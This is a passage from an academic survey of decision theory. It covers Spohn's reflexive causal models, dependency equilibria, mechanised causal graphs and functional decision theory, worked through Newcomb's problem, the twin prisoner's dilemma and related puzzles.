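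Spohn also accepts Eells's assumption that the agent knows her own decision situation, and this creates a further difficulty. Once she knows it, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act in Spohn's graph too. He solves this by removing the decision node, this knowledge, and everything that follows from the knowledge, such as her forecast of her own act. He argues that the smaller model still contains everything that determines which act is best. The larger model adds only her belief that she is in the situation the smaller one describes.

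### The toxin puzzle and early decisions

Spohn thinks his case is more convincing for a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device that reads your brain will check whether you have the intention, and the reward depends only on its reading, so you don't have to drink. But by noon, drinking will gain you nothing, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it.

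If you make your real decision at noon, the decision situation comes too late to affect the reading. You will not drink, and the device will find no intention to drink. If you are already decided before midnight, the graph is

drinking ← decision situation → reading → reward

Reduction then gives an arrow from drinking to the reading. In the resulting model, drinking brings you $10,000 and makes you sick for a few hours, so you should decide to drink, and at noon you do.

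The main objection is that you could change your mind at noon and would have good reason to, so Spohn's argument seems to assume that people can bind themselves in advance. He answers that people often settle their plans early, as when they choose holidays months ahead or go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning. He also holds that being decided includes intending to stick to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. In his formal definition, each act has exactly one decision node. He grants that people sometimes decide twice, as when a fiancée sincerely promises to marry and just as sincerely changes her mind two weeks later. But the model represents the agent's own view of her situation, and anyone who expects to decide again later has not really decided yet.

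This makes the early decision a coherent idea, but it does not show that a rational person could make one in Kavka's case. People usually still want their holiday when the day arrives, whereas the toxin drinker has nothing to gain by drinking at noon. Spohn replies that she empties the glass without further thought. That describes how a committed person behaves, but it does not explain how she could become committed if she knows what her reasons will be at noon. So the objection is right that the argument depends on commitment, although the argument does not require outside enforcement, such as a penalty for backing out.

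Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has made the forecast. He suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered the question. He acknowledges that this suggestion may be a weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists it is the only one.

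The suggestion is more plausible for a deterministic program, whose code settles what it will decide before it learns about the boxes. But the predictor's forecast then depends on the code, which exists before the program has any beliefs about the boxes. Spohn's decision node combines the agent's decision rule with the state of mind in which she applies it, whereas a mechanised causal graph has a separate node for the rule. This matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent deliberates after seeing the full box, her decision situation includes the belief that it is full. That belief is an effect of the prediction, so the situation cannot also cause the prediction without creating a loop. Spohn's argument can apply to this version only if the agent decided what to do before she looked.

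### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, first used reflexive models to defend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The defence relies on a new kind of equilibrium, which he had thought of in 1982 but dismissed as nonsense because it seemed to require each player's act to influence the other's.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none of them can do better by changing only their own choice. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) describes a *dependency equilibrium*, which allows the players' choices to be correlated. It is a probability distribution over combinations of acts. For each player, every act with positive probability must have the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. If an act has probability zero, its conditional probabilities are undefined,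 so the definition uses the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every combination has positive probability.

The prisoner's dilemma makes a good example. Spohn uses the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein do for their two programs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Let x be the probability that a given player cooperates. Let r be the probability that the other cooperates if she does, and s the probability that the other cooperates if she defects. Then

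E[U | cooperate] = 2r

E[U | defect] = 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s

If both acts have positive probability, they must be equally good, so r = s + ½. Suppose also that the players are symmetric, so that each is as likely as the other to be the only one who defects. This means that x(1 − r) = (1 − x)s. Solving the two equations gives

r = (1 + x)/2 and s = x/2

and each player's expected utility is 1 + x. For x = ½, the probabilities are:

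| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Player defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A cooperator then has a three-in-four chance of meeting another cooperator, so its expected payoff is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. A defector has a one-in-four chance of meeting a cooperator, so its expected payoff is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1, which is also 1.5. At x = 0 both players defect, as they do in the only Nash equilibrium. At x = 1 both cooperate and get 2 each.

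Cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, but so is defection. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove more generally that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself one. They also show that some dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing differently is then an equilibrium, in which each player believes the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. If players also followed a rule of choosing an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting another, they would have to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Spohn and colleagues leave open how players should choose among equilibria in general.

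The correlation also needs a causal explanation. Spohn proposes that the players' decision situations are entangled and provide a common cause of their acts. Spohn and colleagues give the example of two criminals whose long career together let them form linked beliefs, which they can keep in separate cells. Spohn and colleagues suppose that the players' states of mind interact before either player acts. A shared past that only shaped each mind separately would not be enough, because it would be like the gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, which Spohn tells the smoker to ignore.

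Two copies of a program that never communicate do not meet this condition. Their shared code is a common cause of two separate decision situations. Reducing and truncating that graph leaves no arrow from one program's act to the other's, so CDT still recommends defection. CDT would recommend cooperation if a single decision node had arrows to both acts. But a variable in Spohn's graphs belongs to a particular time, and usually to a particular place, object or person, whereas the two programs may be running on different machines.

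### Decision theories as variables

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also adds the sources of the agent's choice to the graph, but represents them with two variables in an ordinary structural causal model. D is the decision theory the agent follows, and M is her subjective model of the world. An individual agent is one setting n of all the background variables, so a probability distribution over these settings describes a population. U(a) is the utility an agent would get if an intervention set her act to a. Its average over the population, E[U(a)], equals E[U | do(a)].

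For an agent whose subjective model is m, Sjölander defines three theories:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a; m].
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U(a); m].
- *Personal decision theory* (PDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U(a, n) | n; m], the utility that the agent expects the act to give her in particular.

On these definitions, EDT and CDT rank acts by population averages. PDT ranks them by what they would do for the individual.

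Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. His own measure takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow the same theory d, for example through education. The measure is E[U(d)], the average utility that would result. He shows that PDT does at least as well as every other theory under two assumptions:

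1. Each agent's subjective model is correct about the quantities that her theory uses.
2. The theory she follows affects her utility only through her act.

The second assumption implies that a theory's performance depends only on the acts it leads to. The first implies that PDT leads each agent to the act that is best for her, so no other theory can do better. CDT leads everyone to the act that is best on average. EDT also leads everyone to a single act, so CDT does at least as well as EDT. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the rest, and that utility is 1 for people who do what is better for them and 0 for everyone else. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, average utility is 1.

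The result depends heavily on the first assumption. An agent with a correct model for PDT knows exactly what each act would bring her, so nobody can improve on her choice. CDT would also come closer to PDT if its agents could take account of what they know about themselves, as they can in the version MacDermott and colleagues use. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT as maximising the individual's utility.

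In his model of Newcomb's problem, A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one. Y is 1 if the predictor foresaw two-boxing and 0 otherwise. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, her utility is

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

The prediction depends on traits such as age, sex and education. It may also depend on D, if the predictor can detect signs of the agent's decision theory in her eye movements or brain activity. D is then a common cause of the act and the prediction, much like Spohn's decision situation. Sjölander's CDT agent still takes both boxes, because she evaluates an intervention on A, which does not change Y. PDT also recommends both boxes. EDT recommends one box if the probability that Y = 1 is more than x/z, or 0.001, higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers. If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, this means an accuracy above 0.5005, which is Neal's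 threshold.

An arrow from D to Y violates the second assumption, so PDT may no longer be the best theory. To compare the theories, Sjölander assumes that any two that prescribe the same act for everyone are equally likely to lead to a prediction of two-boxing. Let Δ be how much more likely that prediction would be if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Then

E[U(CDT)] − E[U(EDT)] = x − zΔ

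CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if it is above. When the predictor relies only on traits that the agent's theory does not affect, Δ is 0 and CDT earns $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor has been. When the agent's theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT earns $999,000 more. A causal theorist can accept both figures and still take two boxes, since the figures concern which theory to promote before the prediction.

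Sjölander adds that a theory that prescribes randomising may do better than both. If p is the probability of taking both boxes and q(p) is the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing, the average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). For Neal's predictor with three simulations, q(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and the average payoff is highest at the probability Neal recommends.

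## Mechanised causal graphs, which separate the act from the decision rule

Spohn and Sjölander each add a cause of the act to the causal graph. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a cause for every variable, including the prediction. The added cause of the act is the agent's decision rule. A theorist can then intervene on the rule and let the act follow from it, which matters when a predictor has studied the rule.

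### Mechanism nodes

A mechanised graph is an ordinary causal graph in which each variable has one additional parent, its *mechanism*. The mechanism sets the probabilities of the variable's values given its other parents. In the kitten graph, for example, the mechanism of illness sets a 90% chance of illness for carriers of the parasite and 10% for non-carriers. A structural causal model already has this information in its equations, but turning it into a variable allows it to have causes and effects.

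*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier version by the statistician Philip Dawid, who drew the extra parents in 2002 but no arrows between them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) added arrows between mechanisms to show how players in a game choose their rules. These arrows lead only into decision rules, because a player may adapt her rule to how the game works and to the other players' rules.

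Their main example is a hiring game. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm sees only whether a worker went to university. In one equilibrium, all workers go and the firm would hire only those who went. Now suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university at random. If the firm set its rule without knowing about the lottery, it still hires only graduates, and workers get an average of

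½ × 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 1.75

If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its rule, it also knows that a degree reveals nothing about a worker. The average worker is worth hiring, so it hires everyone, and workers get

5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25

The lottery intervenes on the worker's act in the first case and on her decision rule in the second. An arrow leads from her rule to the firm's.

Kenton and colleagues used arrows between mechanisms to define agents, which they propose are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right. 75% of the time, it ends up on the side it chose, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and going left with probability 30%. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the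 left, and the mouse learned of this, the mouse would change its policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

They also describe an agent whose act does not affect its own payoff but whose decision rule does, because a second agent responds to that rule. Their method assumes that agents do not exploit this kind of influence, and they leave open which agents would learn to exploit it. An agent in Newcomb's problem has a similar opportunity, with the predictor in place of the second agent.

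### Three calculations on one graph

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, which sets how likely the predictor is to foresee each act. Leaving out the mechanism of the money, the graph is

prediction mechanism ← decision rule → act

prediction mechanism → prediction → money ← act

The decision rule takes the place of the vague "predisposition" in the usual graph. Let a be an act, r a decision rule and o whatever the agent has observed. The three main decision theories then become three calculations:

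- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | a, o].
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a), o].
- *Functional decision theory* (FDT): choose the rule r with the highest E[U | do(r)].

In the original problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing. EDT treats her act as evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction and the money. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from rule to act, so the act gives no information about the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction. It therefore assigns $990,000 to the rule of taking one box and $11,000 to the rule of taking both, the same figures that EDT assigns to the acts.

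Yudkowsky and Soares, who named FDT, define it slightly differently. Their agent chooses only her decision function's output for the present observation. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues have her choose the whole rule.

### Transparent Newcomb and updatelessness

The theories differ more in the transparent version, where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, the four decision rules have these expected payoffs:

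| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 1% | $10,010 |

An agent who follows FDT compares these payoffs and adopts the first rule. The extra $10 over the second rule comes from the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and the agent takes the $1,000.

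Agents who follow EDT or CDT take both boxes whatever they see. Once an agent knows that the box is full, her act gives her no further evidence about its contents, so under both theories she compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for two. MacDermott and colleagues write in one sentence that CDT agents take one box here, but this is a slip, since their formula and their table of verdicts both give two-boxing. Before the prediction, these agents can expect only $11,000. They would want to commit to leaving the $1,000 behind if they find the box full, because this would raise their expected winnings to $990,010.

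MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent can get the same result without binding herself, by acting the way she would have wanted to bind herself to act. They call this *updatelessness*, a term from a 2009 post by Wei Dai. In a mechanised graph, an updateless agent calculates by evaluating rules instead of acts, without conditioning on her observation.

She needs both changes. If she evaluates rules but still conditions on seeing a full box, the box is certain to be full under every rule, so the best rules are those under which she takes both boxes. If she ignores the observation but intervenes on her act, the calculation is the same as CDT's in the original problem, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

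A causal theorist can accept the whole table and still take both boxes, because the table ranks the rules as they stand before the forecast. The mechanised graph shows that the two sides are doing different calculations, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

The argument from binding also involves two decisions, whether to bind oneself and which boxes to take, but MacDermott and colleagues define their theories only for problems with one decision. With several decisions, a policy would consist of several rules, and the agent would need a principle for deciding whether to reconsider the later ones.

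### Why predicting the rule creates no cycle

If the predictor in the transparent problem forecasts the act itself, the graph contains a cycle:

act → prediction → act

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle by requiring accurate predictions to depend on the decision rule instead:

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → act ← decision rule

No arrow leads back to the decision rule. The rule lists the agent's response to each thing she might see, so the predictor can study it before the agent sees anything. A theorist can choose any probabilities for the prediction given the rule, and for the act given the rule and the prediction, and the two sets will always be consistent.

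The contrary agent, who does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, remains a difficulty even if the arrow from act to prediction stands only for a correlation. Suppose we are told only that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box, and empty in 99% of cases where she takes both. The contrary agent makes this statistical claim false too. The philosopher Christopher Meacham rules out such agents by stipulation.

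A mechanised graph can include the contrary agent and stay consistent because it allows the forecast of her act to be wrong. Keeping the predictor accurate still requires Drescher's wording, which specifies the response she forecasts.

Cycles can still arise among the mechanisms. If two players each adapt their rule to the other's, the arrows between their rules run in both directions. Hammond and colleagues allow such cycles, and the solutions then correspond to the game's equilibria. There may be several equilibria or none. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such cycles by modelling the world from one agent's point of view, so the other agent's rule can depend on hers but not the reverse.

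### Two readings of the twins' rule

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the recommended action depends on what counts as intervening on the agent's decision rule. A computer compiles the same source code for both twins, and MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the result.

On the physical reading, the agent's rule is the compiled program on her own machine. Changing it leaves the other machine alone, and the graph is

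agent's rule ← source code → twin's rule

On the logical reading, her rule is the way this source code compiles wherever it runs. Changing it changes the twin too:

agent's rule → twin's rule

With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, defection is worth 1 more than cooperation in the physical graph, whatever the twin does. In the logical graph, cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1. Moving from acts to rules is therefore not enough to make CDT recommend cooperation. EDT recommends cooperation on both graphs, because in both the agent's act is evidence about her twin's act.

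Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as heuristics rather than as formal mathematical objects. The twin problem supports his complaint, because the phrase "the agent's policy" fits two graphs that lead to opposite conclusions.

Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues hold that the physical and logical graphs coincide in the transparent version, so that anyone who intervenes on the rule will take one box. This is true if the predictor examined the compiled program that the agent later runs. But if she compiled her own copy from the source code, then on the physical reading changing the agent's program would not change the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. The arrow from the rule to the prediction also requires the rule to exist before the prediction, much as Spohn requires the decision to exist before it.

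The logical reading conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' recommendation to choose variables so that no value of one logically excludes a value of another. Two runs of the same program break this rule if their outputs are separate variables. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, run into a similar problem with utilities. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are related logically, not causally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore take utilities out of the graph and treat them as functions of its variables. This works because nothing else in the graph depends on utilities. A twin's output is harder to leave out because it affects the payoffs.

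### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is evidential if it conditions on the agent's option, causal if it intervenes in a physical graph, and functional if it intervenes in a logical one. It is also either updateful or updateless. EDT and CDT are updateful, and FDT is updateless, which leaves three other combinations:

- *Updateless EDT*: choose the rule r with the highest E[U | r].
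- *Updateless CDT*: choose the rule r with the highest E[U | do(r)] in a physical graph.
- *Updateful FDT*: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a), o] in a logical graph.

FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT, but in a logical graph. The verdicts of the six theories are:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
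| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updatelessness alone determines the verdict in transparent Newcomb. It makes no difference in the twin problem, because the twins observe nothing before they choose.

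As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, updateful FDT was new. They suggest reversing the arrow between rule and act to get its graph, so that choosing an act determines what the agent's rule must have been. They note that it resembles Spohn's theory, which has a shadow arrow from the act to the prediction. Under his theory, though, two copies that never communicate should defect.

Scott Garrabrant had earlier proposed three axes, one of which was whether the agent takes herself to control a physical event or the output of an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues merge this axis with the first because the distinction makes no difference to evidential theories. Evidence about what an agent decides in one situation is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

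The six theories give only four patterns of verdicts on these three problems, because EDT agrees with updateful FDT and updateless EDT agrees with FDT. The toxoplasmosis problem may separate updateless EDT from FDT. If the parasite influences people's decision rules, having a rule of petting kittens is evidence of infection, so updateless EDT may advise against it. FDT recommends petting the kitten, because intervening on the rule cuts the arrow from the parasite. MacDermott and colleagues question whether such problems are well-defined, and think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

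### How an agent could learn the graph

The substitute is attractive because nobody knows how to obtain the graph FDT requires. MacDermott and colleagues describe what the other theories need. EDT needs only a record of what similar agents see, do and receive when they face the problem. Updateless EDT also needs a record of the agents' decision rules. For CDT, an experimenter can assign acts at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns decision rules at random.

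Evaluating decision rules also removes a difficulty in the case of the careless assistant, where we could not tell from statistics whether the contents of the box depended on the program or on the act. Intervening on the program changes the contents in both graphs, so an agent that evaluates rules should take one box whichever graph is correct.

For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues can describe the intervention only informally, as a change in how every instance of the source code compiles. They admit that they cannot say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would follow from it. An experimenter could change all exact copies of the agent at once, but this would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that, 80% of the time, does whatever the agent does. It is not a copy, but a change in the agent's algorithm would still affect it. To carry out the intervention,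 the experimenter would already have to know which programs depend on the agent's in this way.

A 2026 experiment avoids this problem by having the predictor read the agent's policy directly. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

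p(2α − 1) + 1 − α

The transparent box holds $1. If the other box can hold M dollars, the agent's average payoff is

M × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if M(2α − 1) is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. For M = 1,000, it should always take one box if α is above 0.5005, which is again Neal's threshold. The agent consistently found the best policy, but the experiment used a world model made for Newcomb-like problems, so it does not show that an agent could discover for itself that the prediction depends on its policy.

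Other recent work on mechanised graphs has mostly concerned games. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a survey, leaves out counterfactual questions about games because their practical utility is "under scrutiny". The omission does not affect the six theories, which need only conditioning and intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues use mechanised graphs to determine when a group counts as a single agent. They mainly assume that each member chooses the best response to the others' rules, which would make the twins defect. They mention that other notions of rationality may be relevant when artificial agents interact with copies of themselves or read each other's parameters, but leave detailed study of these to future work.

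## Logical nodes in functional decision theory

In the logical version of a mechanised graph, an intervention on the agent's rule changes every machine that runs it. Functional decision theory (FDT) was built around such interventions. Its graphs contain a *logical node*, a variable that stands for a mathematical fact, such as the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows lead from that node to every place where something computes the function, including the agent's own act. The agent decides by setting the node and following the arrows.

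### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky published the first version, *timeless decision theory*, in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that he supported it with a thought experiment about an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her forecast, this agent would bind herself to take one box, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. But where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion. The usual causal graph is the same for both problems, with a common cause behind the act and the outcome. Since the agent treats the two problems differently when she can act early enough, the graph leaves out something that matters to her.

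*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless theory. Let F(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when she observes x. FDT recommends the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(x) = a)]. A CDT agent conditions on what she observes, but an FDT agent uses her observation only to determine which node she sets. For example, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has one node for her response to a full box and another for her response to an empty one. The full-box node has an arrow to the prediction, and the contents of the box determine which node controls her act.

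An agent who sees a full box chooses the value of F(full). One-boxing is then better whatever she would do if the second box were empty, as in the comparison of the four decision rules. To evaluate taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the second box is probably empty, although she can see that it is full.

The definition is self-referential, because F takes the agent's model of the world as an input and that model contains a node for F. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The model only needs a name for F's output, not its value, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

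### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function, as when two calculators work out the same sum. The calculators usually have common causes, such as the history of arithmetic on Earth, but subjunctive dependence doesn't require any. If we found a calculator on the far side of the universe that gave the same answers as ours, we might conclude that aliens had discovered arithmetic independently.

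A logical node can connect two copies of a program that never communicate. Spohn's decision node cannot do this because it belongs to a particular time and usually a particular place. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist in any deeper sense, and they deny that a signal passes between an act and an earlier prediction of it.

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down a calculator's answer to a sum, her writing depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. This example stretches the paper's definition of subjunctive dependence, in which two systems compute the same function, because the scribe doesn't compute the sum. It relies on a second test, whether she would have written something else if the output had been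 different.

Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

### The twins and the termite letter

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the graph is

agent's act ← output of the decision function → twin's act

For exact twins, setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and earns the agent $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" earns her $1,000, so she cooperates.

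Soares and Levinstein think a decent approximation of the agent should also vary with her. If the twin matches her with probability m, whichever act she considers, and a lone defector still gets $1,001,000, then

E[U | do(output = cooperate)] = m × $1,000,000

E[U | do(output = defect)] = m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000

Cooperation is better if m is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

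Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same answer here. To separate the theories, Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these holds:

1. There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
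2. There are termites, and she will not pay.

She receives the letter. If she follows EDT, she pays, because paying would show that the house is sound. With FDT she compares her options before the letter arrives. Let t be the probability of termites. If her function's output is to pay, the letter comes only when there are none, and her expected loss is

t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

If her decision function outputs refusal, the letter comes only when there are termites, and her expected loss is t × $1,000,000. Refusing is cheaper because her decision affects when she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. CDT also recommends refusing, and so does updateless EDT, as long as the rule she follows isn't evidence about whether she has termites. The case therefore counts against ordinary EDT, but it doesn't show that a decision theory needs a logical node.

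### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein use smaller stakes for Death in Damascus than the earlier version does. Survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. A CDT agent who is at first 90% confident that she will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. On Joyce's account, she again ends up indifferent between the two, and 50.05% confident that she will stay.

In the FDT graph, arrows lead from the output of her decision function to her own location and to Death's. She dies in Damascus if she sets the output to "stay", and dies in Aleppo having lost $1 if she sets it to "flee", so she stays. The calculation doesn't use her beliefs about what she will do.

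An agent who follows FDT also buys the truly random coin that Carl refused. In Ahmed's version of that offer, where fleeing is free, the agent expects $499 from buying the coin (half of $1,000, less the $1 price) and $0 from choosing either city without it.

Some causal theorists may reject Joyce's account of such cases, so Soares and Levinstein add a problem that doesn't depend on it. In it, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

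| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than going to either city, wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities and gets $0. An agent following FDT or EDT compares only the three cases in which Death is where she is, so she climbs and gets $500. Soares and Levinstein mention Spohn's theory as a possible exception among causal theories.

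A causal theorist can say that, given where Death actually is, the climber would have done better in a city. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes the causal way of imagining alternatives. Every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own dominance principle, so we can't use dominance to choose between them. The Olympus case still shows a clear drawback of the causal view, because the agent knows in advance that she will get nothing.

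### Causes of the decision

A function's output for a given input is a fixed mathematical fact, so nothing physical can cause it. In a graph with a logical node for "pet the kitten", no arrow can lead from the parasite to that node. The parasite could still affect which function a person runs, or prevent her from acting on the function's output. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the decision function as the sole cause of the act, so there the parasite could influence the act only by affecting which function she runs.

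Soares and Levinstein work through a similar case from Joyce. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. Since the lesion cannot change what FDT recommends, the problem needs further details about how it influences people. Soares and Levinstein suppose that a person's wiring settles the act with probability y, and otherwise she does what FDT recommends. The recommendation has no effect on who has the lesion, so recommending shooting adds

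(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless y is 1, so FDT recommends shooting. Soares and Levinstein grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

Soares and Levinstein draw a different graph for the Psychopath Button, a case from Andy Egan. The button would kill all psychopaths, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press it. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live with them than die. Soares and Levinstein assume that psychopathy is a disposition to act in certain ways, so they draw an arrow from the decision function to psychopathy. On this graph you shouldn't press the button. They acknowledge that one could instead treat psychopathy like the lesion, as something that partly controls what people do. FDT could then recommend pressing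 if you were unlikely to be a psychopath to begin with. The recommendation depends on whether the graph includes the arrow from the decision function to psychopathy, and the description of the problem doesn't settle that.

### Where the arrows come from

Nobody yet knows how to obtain the graph that FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory, and they are not sure it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework. FDT therefore takes the graph as given, and a separate literature tries to derive its arrows.

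FDT's proponents hope that the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions is technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when someone is predicting them and can work out how the prediction would change if they chose differently. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, which weakens the comparison. An agent who understands FDT can be almost certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, yet she still has to suppose that her function outputs the decision to take both.

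The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory a "promissory note". He points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by learning only where you come from. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. Abram Demski suggested to him that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replies that they would then lose much of their case, since the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He assumes that all one-boxers share this intuition, but Neal, for instance, recommends one-boxing only when the predictor simulates the agent.

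Defenders of FDT have a better answer for a predictor who knows only how you chose in the past. If the same function produced your earlier choices and your present one, a forecast based on the earlier choices also depends on that function. But each logical node represents the function's output for a particular input, and your earlier choices had different inputs. The answer therefore works only if outputs for similar inputs vary together. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT still needs a theory of similarity between algorithms.

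MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in a predictor can reverse FDT's recommendation. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it recommends smoking in the lesion case. Now suppose someone examines people for the condition to work out who will one-box, and fills the boxes accordingly. She seems to be a predictor, so a defender of FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing. There are many possible cases in between, in which the agent filling the boxes understands less and less of what she is doing, and at some point the recommendation must change.

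A change of recommendation is not a problem in itself. EDT also switches from two-boxing to one-boxing as the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, but the two options are then almost equally good. The objection is serious if dependence is all or nothing, because a slight change in how a 99% accurate predictor works would then raise the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate them.

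### When two machines compute the same function

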